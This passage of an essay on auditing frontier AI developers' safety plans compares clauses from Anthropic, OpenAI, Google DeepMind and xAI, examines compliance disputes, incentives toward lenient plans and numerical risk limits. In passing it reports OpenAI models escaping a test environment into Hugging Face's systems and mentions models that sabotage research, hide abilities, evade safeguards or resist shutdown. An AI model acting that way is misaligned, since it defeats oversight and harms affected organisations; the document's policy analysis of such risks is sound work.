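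A duty is precise enough to audit if two competent auditors with the same evidence would probably agree on whether the developer had met it. Accountants mean roughly this when they require criteria to be measurable.

### How the wording of four developers' plans compares

Anthropic's current plan is version 3.4, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The comparison includes both of OpenAI's documents. xAI published a full plan in August 2025, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks these policies. The table gives one clause from each document that an auditor could test and one that an auditor would struggle to test.

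| Plan | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Publish each new version by the day it takes effect | Get extra approval if the case for going ahead relies heavily on risks from other developers' models; nothing fixes how heavily |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Test every covered model "prior to deployment" and report to the SAG | Use outside evaluators if OpenAI decides a model warrants it, "when available and feasible" |
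| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Publish material changes with reasons "within 30 days of the update" | Apply "appropriate" mitigations |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Protect against misuse risks at "Security Level 2+" | Involve outside parties "where required or appropriate" |
| xAI, August 2025 | Don't deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK | The same clause, on the question of which models it covers |

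Google's security clause passes because it builds on a level defined by the research organisation RAND. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that Google added measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government, so an auditor could compare the company's controls with both the RAND level and the added measures. The failing clause comes from *The Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind's web page summarising its approach. Anthropic's plan also has a section headed "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety". Judging by its heading, most of that section is advice to the whole industry, so an auditor should hesitate to list any of it as a duty on Anthropic.

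xAI's clause has the most exact number in the table, and it still led to a dispute. A week after publishing the plan, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company's explanation was that the model was designed for coding and so the limit didn't apply. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts as an agent. Whoever is right about the danger, the clause needed a sentence listing the models it covered. It is easy to see a percentage and assume that the rest of a clause must be equally exact.

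### Making a vague clause auditable

A clause in Google's plan in early 2026 shows what an auditor gains from better wording. It committed the company to new evaluations when an update had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12 Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied, but later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week afterwards Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which Gallagher takes as a sign that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

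Nobody outside Google can tell whether it broke the clause. Even an auditor with full access might not be able to tell, because the clause doesn't define "material". The table compares the clause with two invented rewrites. The figures in the last row only illustrate the form such a clause could take, and finding the right ones would require research.

| Wording | Evidence the auditor would need | What people could still dispute |
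|---|---|---|
| Evaluate an update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | Messages or minutes showing that someone considered the question | Almost everything, including who had to decide |
| "The safety team evaluates every materially improved update before release" | The release log and the date of each evaluation | Whether an improvement was material |
| "Before any version reaches users under any product name, the release manager compares it with the last fully evaluated version on the five benchmarks in Annex A. If any score has risen by ten percentage points, the safety team repeats the full evaluation on that exact version. Both sign a dated record that identifies the version" | The release log, version identifiers, raw scores, evaluation results and signed record | Whether the five benchmarks are the right ones |

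If ARC-AGI-2 were one of the five, a rise of 53.5 points would have triggered the last wording regardless of whether anyone considered the change material. The version identifier would also have shown whether Deep Think was running on the model that Google had already evaluated. However, an update might make a model much better at biology without changing any of the five scores. The new clause would miss this, while the original wording would at least have allowed someone to call the update meaningful. A developer could keep both, using the numbers as a minimum and requiring a named person to record a judgement about everything else.

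### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that its own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group argued that OpenAI had therefore also broken California's SB 53, which had taken effect in January. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance".

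The wording at issue is in a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For models with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column includes "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to stop a model from working against its developer, for example by sabotaging research, while the developer's staff use it. The adjacent column, which describes the risk, has a sentence beginning "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" about how models able to bypass OpenAI's technical controls could undermine its handling of every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack or something similar, without human direction.

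The Midas Project reads the safeguards column as having no condition about autonomy, so in its view High cybersecurity capability was enough to trigger the duty. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI read the condition in the risk column as applying to the safeguards too. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI wrote that it "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability was combined with long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions. The company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

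The Midas Project's reading seems more natural. Another table in the OpenAI framework already calls for a misalignment safeguards report when long-range autonomy coincides with High capability in any tracked category, so the cybersecurity row would add very little if it applied only to that combination. But an auditor could not treat OpenAI's reading as absurd, because safeguards normally address the risk described next to them.

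The framework also allows a middle course, because it lists lack of autonomous capability among the claims a company can make to show that a misaligned model couldn't cause severe harm. OpenAI could have accepted that the duty applied and tried to meet it by arguing, in a formal Safeguards Report, that the model wasn't autonomous enough to be dangerous. An auditor should then be able to find that report, setting out the evidence and its limitations, and the SAG's decision on it. If lack of autonomy instead removes the duty, the auditor looks only for a finding about autonomy.

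The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts. In the same document, it interpreted its cybersecurity results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model keep making progress over tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges when Irregular, a security lab, tested it on multi-stage cyber operations.

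OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months. But the monitoring examined activity after the fact, and the company conceded that it didn't protect against harm in the way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal deployment. If the Midas Project read the disputed sentence correctly, OpenAI would have had trouble showing that it complied. The monitoring didn't have to meet that standard if OpenAI's reading was correct and the finding on autonomy was sound.

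The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling on the allegation seems to have followed. In May OpenAI made the Frontier Governance Framework its plan under SB 53. The framework doesn't contain the disputed line, so an auditor who checked OpenAI only against that plan would no longer come across the question.

The argument resumed in July, after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, as saying that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asking where the safeguards were. His question is fair, but it concerns different models and doesn't settle what GPT-5.3-Codex could do. The *MultiState Letter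 to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), in which state attorneys general told the company in August that it may have broken state and federal law, was also about the breach.

Later that month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to rate a new model, Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity, the level above High. The clarification promised in February had apparently not yet appeared.

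The definition of the Critical level also contains an unclear phrase. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston pointed out that this could require a flaw of the most severe kind, such as one giving deep control of an operating system, so the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have qualified. OpenAI repeated the phrase in the Frontier Governance Framework, so an auditor working from either document should ask what it means before a model comes close to the level.

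### What to do with a clause no one can audit

The auditor's first option is to ask the developer for a written interpretation. Sometimes one email is enough. The Frontier Governance Framework promises "27/7/365 incident response capabilities", for example, and OpenAI would presumably confirm that "27" should be "24". When a clause is harder to interpret, the developer gains most from this option, because it chooses the meaning. If it chooses after the event, it can pick the meaning that fits what it did. OpenAI published its note on GPT-5.3-Codex when it released the model, which was better than waiting for an accusation but too late for anyone to object before the release.

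An auditor can limit this advantage by asking for every interpretation before testing begins and requiring the person with authority over the plan to sign and date each one. The auditor should also compare these interpretations with the company's earlier statements. If the developer interprets a clause only after the conduct being audited, and another reading is at least as natural, the auditor can report the result under both. For GPT-5.3-Codex, this would have told readers that OpenAI's compliance depended on which reading was right, which is more useful than just "complied" or "did not comply". The developer should also publish its interpretations, because a private one helps the auditor complete the audit but doesn't correct customers' misunderstanding of the plan.

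The second option is to exclude the clause and say so. This protects the auditor from giving an opinion on something nobody could verify. Readers benefit if they notice the exclusion. The developer may benefit more, since it keeps an impressive sentence in its plan and gets a clean report on everything else. The auditor should therefore name the excluded clause beside the conclusion and briefly explain what it was about. A hospital reading Birch's report would learn much more from "We did not test the commitment to apply appropriate mitigations" than from "certain clauses were outside our scope".

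The auditor can also decline the work, and should do so if the clauses connecting dangerous test results to a release decision are too vague to audit, because the remaining clauses would mostly cover administrative matters. Declining protects readers from a misleading report but doesn't give them a better one, and the auditor loses the fee. The developer loses time and perhaps some reputation, although it may find a less careful firm. Telling the developer which clauses caused the refusal would let it try to fix them.

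Auditors will usually serve readers best by first asking the developer how it interprets unclear parts of the plan, then excluding whatever remains unclear. They should decline the audit only if those exclusions would leave little worth testing.

### Whether precision rewards trivial promises

A developer that wants a clean report could respond by promising only small things that are easy to check. The comparison of plans gives some support to this worry, because most of the clauses that passed are about reports, dates and publication, while those that failed include outside testing and the strength of mitigations. Gallagher similarly argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the separate document it wrote to satisfy SB 53, because the company designed that document to be easy to pass.

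Precise promises can be as ambitious as vague ones. A promise of "appropriate mitigations" lets the developer decide later how much to do, even though it sounds more serious than a promise to keep a changelog. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes new monitoring that OpenAI now requires for all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. The system samples every token, the small pieces of text that a model processes, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This adds a substantial amount, roughly 20%, to the computing required. An auditor could check training records to see whether the monitoring was on and measure how long the alerts took.

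Precision has a drawback, because it shifts pressure onto the estimates and test results that a plan relies on. A rule that applies above a certain capability works only if someone estimates the capability correctly, and a company may have strong reasons to estimate low. OpenAI had underestimated what the model that escaped in July could do, so it wasn't monitoring it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original plan, said that the plan had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he didn't believe the company had made unreasonable calls. A fixed number can also become a target. After the dispute over its coding model, xAI released another model that scored 49%, just inside its limit of 50%. That may have been a coincidence, but an auditor should look into it.

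The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) advises Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with ones that are "quantitative and risk-tied". The tie to risk matters as much as the number, since a developer can easily measure something that has little to do with the danger. For the same reason, an auditor shouldn't grade a plan by the share of its clauses that pass, because a plan with forty testable promises about paperwork would score higher than one with ten that included a rule for stopping a release.

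An audit is more informative if it follows each danger in the plan from the test to the threshold, the mitigation, and the person who can stop the release. If one of those steps depends on a clause that can't be audited, the auditor should identify that step, however many other clauses passed. A developer would then be unable to use trivial promises to hide gaps where readers most need an answer.

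## How a lenient plan passes an honest audit

A developer can word a lenient plan as precisely as a strict one. In the invented case, anyone with the test results can tell whether a model has reached Birch's threshold, but the threshold may be too high. An honest auditor would pass Birch every year. Over time, audits might encourage other developers to write plans like Birch's.

### Why audits could weaken plans

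A developer can improve its chances of a clean audit report by relaxing its safety plan if four conditions hold. The developer writes the criteria for its own audit, and the auditor checks only whether it met them. A clean report benefits the developer, for example by helping it win a contract or strengthening its position in court. Finally, a stricter plan is easier to breach. Under these conditions, a more thorough auditor gives the developer more reason to relax its plan.

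Developers write most of the criteria that matter. Illinois adds some duties, and the EU Code makes developers justify their risk tiers, but under both the developer picks the threshold. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define metrics and criteria themselves instead of validating approaches the company selected. Auditors with that power could fail a lenient plan, but the Illinois audit duty doesn't give it to them.

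The second step also describes the compliance audits in current laws and bills fairly well. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it keeps this audit light. He compares it to a professor glancing at an essay to confirm that it is complete and on topic, which takes much less work than judging the argument. The comparison is fair about the effort involved, but a professor normally sets the essay question, whereas in these audits the developer writes the plan it is checked against.

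The reward for a clean report is the least certain part, because Illinois won't require audits until 2028 and nobody knows how much customers or courts will value one. Brundage and colleagues recommend building audits into public procurement, which would make a report valuable to any company that sells to governments. Even if nobody reads the report, developers have a reason to avoid breaches, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own plan. However, Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

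If two plans differ only in one threshold, as Alder's and Birch's do, the stricter plan is easier to breach. Real plans differ in many ways at once, so a company might find a strict plan with sensible procedures easier to keep than a lenient one full of deadlines.

Audits can also encourage companies to write more lenient plans. Without an audit, a company can publish demanding promises and miss some of them. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which had committed to share its models' test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually reports them. They also suggest that companies outside the frontier may find ambitious plans easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. Once an auditor checks, a company has to do more or promise less, and promising less is usually easier.

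### An example with invented figures

Suppose that half of 100 developers have adequate plans, and that 70% of developers follow their plans, at the same rate whether the plans are adequate or not. Then 35 developers have an adequate plan and follow it (100 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 35).

Now suppose a law introduces perfect compliance audits, and every developer starts following its plan. The number of developers following an adequate plan rises to 50. But if the reward for a clean report leads some developers to relax their plans until only 30 plans are adequate, that number falls to 30, which is lower than before the audits began, even though all 100 developers get clean reports.

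| Invented situation | Developers with adequate plans | Developers that follow their plans | Developers that do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 50 | 70 | 35 |
| Perfect audits, same plans | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Perfect audits, relaxed plans | 30 | 100 | 30 |

With these figures, audits help if more than 35 plans stay adequate. In general, perfect audits help when *b* is greater than *a* × *f*, where *a* and *b* are the shares of plans that are adequate before and after audits, and *f* is the share of developers that follow their plans before audits. If only 40% of developers had followed their plans before audits, the starting figure would have been 20, and ending at 30 would be an improvement. Audits are therefore most likely to help where developers often fail to follow their plans.

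The result also depends on the assumption of independence. If strict plans are harder to keep, perhaps only half of the developers with adequate plans follow them. The starting figure would then be 25, and audits would still raise it to 30. But if careful companies tend both to write good plans and to keep them, perhaps 90% of the developers with adequate plans follow them. The starting figure would then be 45, and the same relaxation would do much more damage.

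Nobody has measured these shares for real developers, so the example shows only that honest audits could make things worse. It also treats adequacy as all or nothing, which leaves out a way audits could help. A company that reliably runs its tests and guards its weights is probably safer than one that does neither, even if its threshold is too high.

### What discourages developers from relaxing their plans

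Publishing the plan is the simplest check on leniency. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and the next day Fortune (2025) reported the changes and experts' disagreements about them. A company that relaxes its plan can expect questions from journalists, rivals and customers. Publication works less well when readers can't easily see what changed, or when understanding the change takes expert knowledge of biology or cybersecurity.

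Reputation gives developers some reason to write strict plans and keep them. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when it affects hiring or relations with regulators. King expects auditors to protect their reputations too, and notes that the Commerce Department could revoke the licence of an independent verification organization (IVO) that did biased or shoddy work. But compliance auditors wouldn't need that licence under the bill. King also expects developers to avoid auditors known for being slow, incompetent or expensive, but a developer could do that and still prefer an auditor who asks few questions. Licensing alone may not remove this conflict of interest.

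Staff may notice a lenient plan before outsiders do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and to let staff report suspected breaches anonymously. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. This promise may matter most here, because a channel for reporting breaches is of little use to an employee who thinks the company is faithfully following a bad plan.

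Outsiders can't easily judge how much influence safety staff have. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

An insurer that covers a developer's losses has good reason to read the plan critically. But insurers have been asking governments whether they may exclude AI risks, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly. An insurer that excludes catastrophic losses would have little reason to care about Birch's threshold.

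Regulators can do more, because they can reject a plan. The EU's AI Office already has this kind of power, and the FRONTIER Act would have an IVO assess the plans of very large developers. King points out a gap in the bill's definition of a very large developer, which requires both high revenue and high spending. A research venture with no revenue yet could spend well over $10 billion on AI and avoid the assessment. King would make either condition sufficient.

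Some developers also invite scrutiny that goes beyond their plans. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Such evaluations can uncover dangers that the plan doesn't mention. But they are voluntary, and a company with more to hide could refuse them.

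Together, these pressures probably stop developers from publishing absurdly weak plans. They seem less effective against a small change in a technical definition, which may matter a lot but which few people can evaluate.

### How leniency appears in the text

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", which a footnote defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company's legal plan, the OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore count under the legal plan but fall short of the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI says that it set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers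 smaller harms.

The table lists six forms of leniency to look for. A plan may have one of these features for a good reason, so each is a prompt for further questions.

| Form | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High thresholds | Words such as "fully" or "end-to-end", and definitions that require very large losses | OpenAI's definition of severe harm |
| Omitted risks | A short list of dangers, with no reasons for leaving others out | OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, though it gave reasons |
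| Discretion left to executives | "May", "as appropriate", or a safety committee that can only recommend | OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations |
| Exceptions when competitors act | "Marginal risk", or comparisons with other developers' models | Google DeepMind's version 3.0 lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors, as Stelling and colleagues found |
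| Exclusion of internal use | Duties that begin only at external release | OpenAI's legal plan applies to models used internally only "in some cases" |
| Easy amendment | No outside approval, no waiting period and no record of changes | xAI dropped its draft's specific capability thresholds from the final plan |

The timing makes the xAI example the most troubling. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with cyber capabilities above the thresholds in its draft plan, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final plan, published in August, left those thresholds out. An auditor who worked only from the final plan would have had no reason to mention them.

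The conditions on exceptions for competitors' actions can make a big difference. OpenAI's plan lets it reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

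The last condition stops two companies with the same rule from undercutting each other in turn, since each would have to keep stronger safeguards than the other. But one careless developer could still lead all the others to weaken their safeguards to just above its own level, if they judged that this added little risk. An auditor can easily check whether OpenAI made the announcement, but checking that its safeguards are still stronger than a rival's would require evidence that the rival has no duty to provide.

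### How Anthropic's plan changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures to keep risk below acceptable levels. Revisions in 2025 kept that commitment but changed what it required. In March, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, reasoning that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels.

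In May Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its security for dangerous models had to withstand, leaving out sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the biological threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from theft by one of the few employees able to steal it. This is a serious argument, but an auditor who found that such an employee could copy the weights would have had a breach to report in April and perhaps none in June.

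Version 3.0, in February 2026, went much further and removed the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which a developer that paused while others continued without strong safeguards would lose its ability to do safety research and leave the least careful companies to set the pace. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", but says it looks likely enough to prepare for.

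Anthropic still makes some conditional promises to delay development. If it had a model able to automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor was close, it would delay as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. It makes a similar promise for when every relevant competitor can show strong safety measures. If the race is close and at least one rival is careless, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing. This may well be the most likely situation, and an auditor could check only whether anyone at the company had considered a pause.

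The new version also gives auditors more to check, including Risk Reports every three to six months that explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Its safety roadmap contains public goals, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". The company therefore has to explain itself more, but is required to stop in fewer cases. GovAI worries that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own plans, but on balance prefers honesty about constraints to "commitments that won't be followed in practice".

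Anthropic later tightened some of its commitments and loosened others. In April 2026 it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside reviews of Risk Reports and gave the Trust a say over who carries them out. In July the company began requiring public disclosure of every redaction, but stopped promising to share the fully unredacted report with all staff who have regular clearance.

The July version also clarified the threshold for automated AI research. If progress in AI held steady only because AI tools were making up for a slowdown elsewhere, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without the tools. The company says it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and has found this hard to define. A critic could reasonably reply that a lab whose research depends that heavily on AI has already reached a dangerous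 point.

### How OpenAI's plan changed

According to Fortune, OpenAI had said before April 2025 that it wouldn't release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. The revised framework dropped the "low" and "medium" levels and kept "High" and "Critical". Under it, OpenAI can release a model with High capability if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI said the lower levels had played no operational part in its work. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that the company was also adding research categories for models that hide their abilities, evade safeguards or resist shutdown.

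OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that it didn't fit the definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions, but kept other policies against political manipulation. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to the research list, partly because the relevant knowledge can't be fully studied outside a classified setting. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the whole revision as sharpening the focus and strengthening the requirements. Some experts praised the clearer categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns.

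The framework's firmest promise was that OpenAI would "halt further development" at Critical capability until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, pointed out that the company hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

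The promise became relevant in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that on August 7 the company had determined that its model Astra might have Critical cyber capability. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads had stopped, but some training and evaluation continued under stricter security. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating.

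An auditor would find it hard to decide whether OpenAI kept its promise. If a model that *may* be Critical triggers the halt, all development of Astra should have stopped until the new standard was ready, but if the new security rules amounted to that standard, training could continue. Either way, the company accepted great cost and delay, which is more than many lenient readings of the text would have required. OpenAI has said it will revise the framework again. The plan will be stronger if the revision sets out a detailed Critical standard, but if it just removes the word "halt", OpenAI will have dropped its strictest rule soon after the rule first applied.

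These revisions are weak evidence that audits cause leniency. They came before any law required an audit, and the companies mostly gave other reasons, such as competition, better tests and practical experience. But the revisions do show that developers will rewrite important promises when keeping them becomes burdensome or awkward, and compliance audits would give them another reason to do so.

### What studies that grade plans can detect

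People began proposing ways to grade safety plans almost as soon as the plans existed. When *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) came out, only four companies had published a plan. The paper proposed seven criteria, with grades from A to F, but didn't apply them to any company.

Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, then graded twelve plans. They gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything. Scores run from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and the Emirati company G42 at 24%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's plan.

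| Area | Median score | Score for matching the best plan on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Companies could improve their governance the most by copying existing practices. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow board committees and risk officers from banking or aviation, whereas methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. Ten of the twelve plans scored at least 50% for setting out how the company decides whether to proceed with a model. None scored above 10% on looking for unknown kinds of risk. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

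The study also found that some plans had become vaguer. xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for automated AI research partly as a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, but version 3.0 of its plan replaced this with "historical rates". Neither company clearly explained its changes. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic, which published its reasoning at length when it removed its commitment to pause.

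Grades like these could work well alongside compliance audits, since grades reward companies for making firm promises and audits discourage them from making empty ones. But Stelling and colleagues scored only whether a commitment was present, so a company could score well for defining its thresholds even if it set them too high, and Alder and Birch might well get the same grade.

Graders also disagree. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also rates Google DeepMind above Meta. The edition Stelling and colleagues discuss uses 33 indicators across six areas and covers much more than the written plan, so a company with modest promises and good research can do better on it than on a test of its promises alone. Grades also go out of date. Anthropic's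 34% is for version 2.2 of its plan, which still had the commitment to pause.

### The case for plans that developers write

Developers know more about their models than any legislator does, and they can act on what they learn. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026. If the original definition had been written into law, a legislature might have taken years to correct it. King similarly argues that technical standards in statutes would at best end up with the wrong numbers and at worst stop applying to the technology.

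Separate plans also let companies try different approaches and copy what works. OpenAI's framework cites Anthropic's policy as a parallel for its reports on capabilities and safeguards, and credits Meta's with helping to inform its criteria for choosing risks. Smaller companies contribute too. On 16 of Stelling and colleagues' 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five they consider leaders in AI capability. A single mandatory plan in 2023 would probably have prevented some of this and might have locked in early mistakes.

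Other industries have tried something similar, called *management-based regulation*, in which the state requires companies to plan for hazards but lets them choose most of the measures. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer examined the approach in food safety, industrial safety and pollution control in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They argued that it suits industries where companies differ a lot and regulators have trouble measuring results, a description that fits frontier AI well.

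There is some evidence that requiring companies to write their own plans can work. Lori Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied American states that required factories to plan how they would prevent pollution. Factories under these laws cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere. The laws generally didn't force companies to carry out their plans, which suggests that planning can lead managers to find improvements they want to make.

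This may not carry over to catastrophic AI risk. A factory may save money by planning to use fewer chemicals, but a developer usually loses money by delaying a model release. American factories also had to report their toxic releases each year, so researchers and neighbours could see whether pollution fell, regardless of what was in the plans. No comparable figure exists for Birch's model. If its threshold is too high, years might pass without an attack, and the company's clean reports would look deserved until one happened.

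## Judging whether a plan is adequate

To judge whether a plan is too lenient, an auditor needs some idea of how much risk is acceptable, and can't just take the developer's word for it. The auditor can find that level in a statute, borrow it from another industry, or infer it from what competitors do. The auditor can also require the developer to argue that the risk is acceptable, then look for flaws in the argument. People have proposed or tried each of these methods, but they can lead to very different judgments of the same plan.

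### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

Under the July 2026 U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, licensed assessors judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

The obvious way to apply this is to multiply the chance of a catastrophe by its cost and compare the result with the benefits. Suppose Birch's model brings benefits worth $40 billion a year and has a 3% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is 0.03 × $1 trillion, or $30 billion a year, so Birch passes. If the true chance is 6%, the expected loss is $60 billion a year and Birch fails. Birch fails at any chance above 4%, so even an error much smaller than a factor of two could change the result.

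A factor of two is a modest error for an estimate like this. The 3% might come from assuming that 15 groups a year try to use the model for an attack, that one in ten gets past the safeguards, and that one in fifty of those succeeds because of the model's help (15 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.03). Doubling all three figures raises the rate to 0.24 attacks a year, or nearly one every four years, and halving them lowers it to below 0.004. An honest auditor could probably defend most rates in that range.

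The benefit is uncertain too, and the bill's definition doesn't specify whether to subtract the benefit people could get elsewhere. If Birch's users could switch to Alder's model and do almost as well, Birch's model might add only $2 billion a year. It would then fail even with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, because the expected loss would be $5 billion.

Passing the test also doesn't show that a developer took sensible precautions. Suppose Alder's extra safeguards would cut Birch's yearly risk from 3% to 2%, reducing the expected loss by $10 billion. Installing them would delay the release by six weeks and cost about $4.6 billion in lost benefits. The safeguards are worth having, but Birch passes without them because its yearly benefits of $40 billion exceed its expected loss of $30 billion. An auditor who uses this test should also check whether any further safeguard would be worth its cost.

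The test is most permissive for very useful models. A model worth $400 billion a year could pass with a 30% yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which few people would call acceptable.

### Numerical limits from aviation and nuclear power

Some older industries set a limit on risk that applies regardless of the benefits. US and European aviation regulators generally require that a failure that would crash an airliner be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of roughly one accident with core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

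To borrow such a limit, an auditor has to define the event it covers, estimate how often each step leading to that event would occur, and compare the result with the limit, preferably with a margin for error. Birch's 3% yearly risk is 300 times the nuclear benchmark, so the same model would fail this test badly even though it would pass the FRONTIER Act's. The gap is arguably even wider, because core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone, whereas Birch's catastrophe would cost $1 trillion.

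A fixed limit is attractive because the auditor can't move it after seeing the results, but it is hard to show that a model meets it. Aircraft engineers can test a part thousands of times, and airlines log millions of flight hours. An auditor relying only on AI models' safety record would need about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of one is below one in 10,000. Twenty models used for a year without a catastrophe would show, with the same confidence, only that the yearly chance is below about 14%. Both figures assume that the risk stays constant, but it can change as models improve and attackers learn.

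The auditor also has to decide what the risk limit applies to. If it applies to each model, a developer with ten models could impose roughly ten times the risk of a developer with one. Numerical limits are easier to justify for quantities that testers can measure repeatedly, such as the share of known dangerous requests that get past a filter. Setting such a limit still requires estimating how much harm those requests would do.

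### Letting auditors propose their own methods

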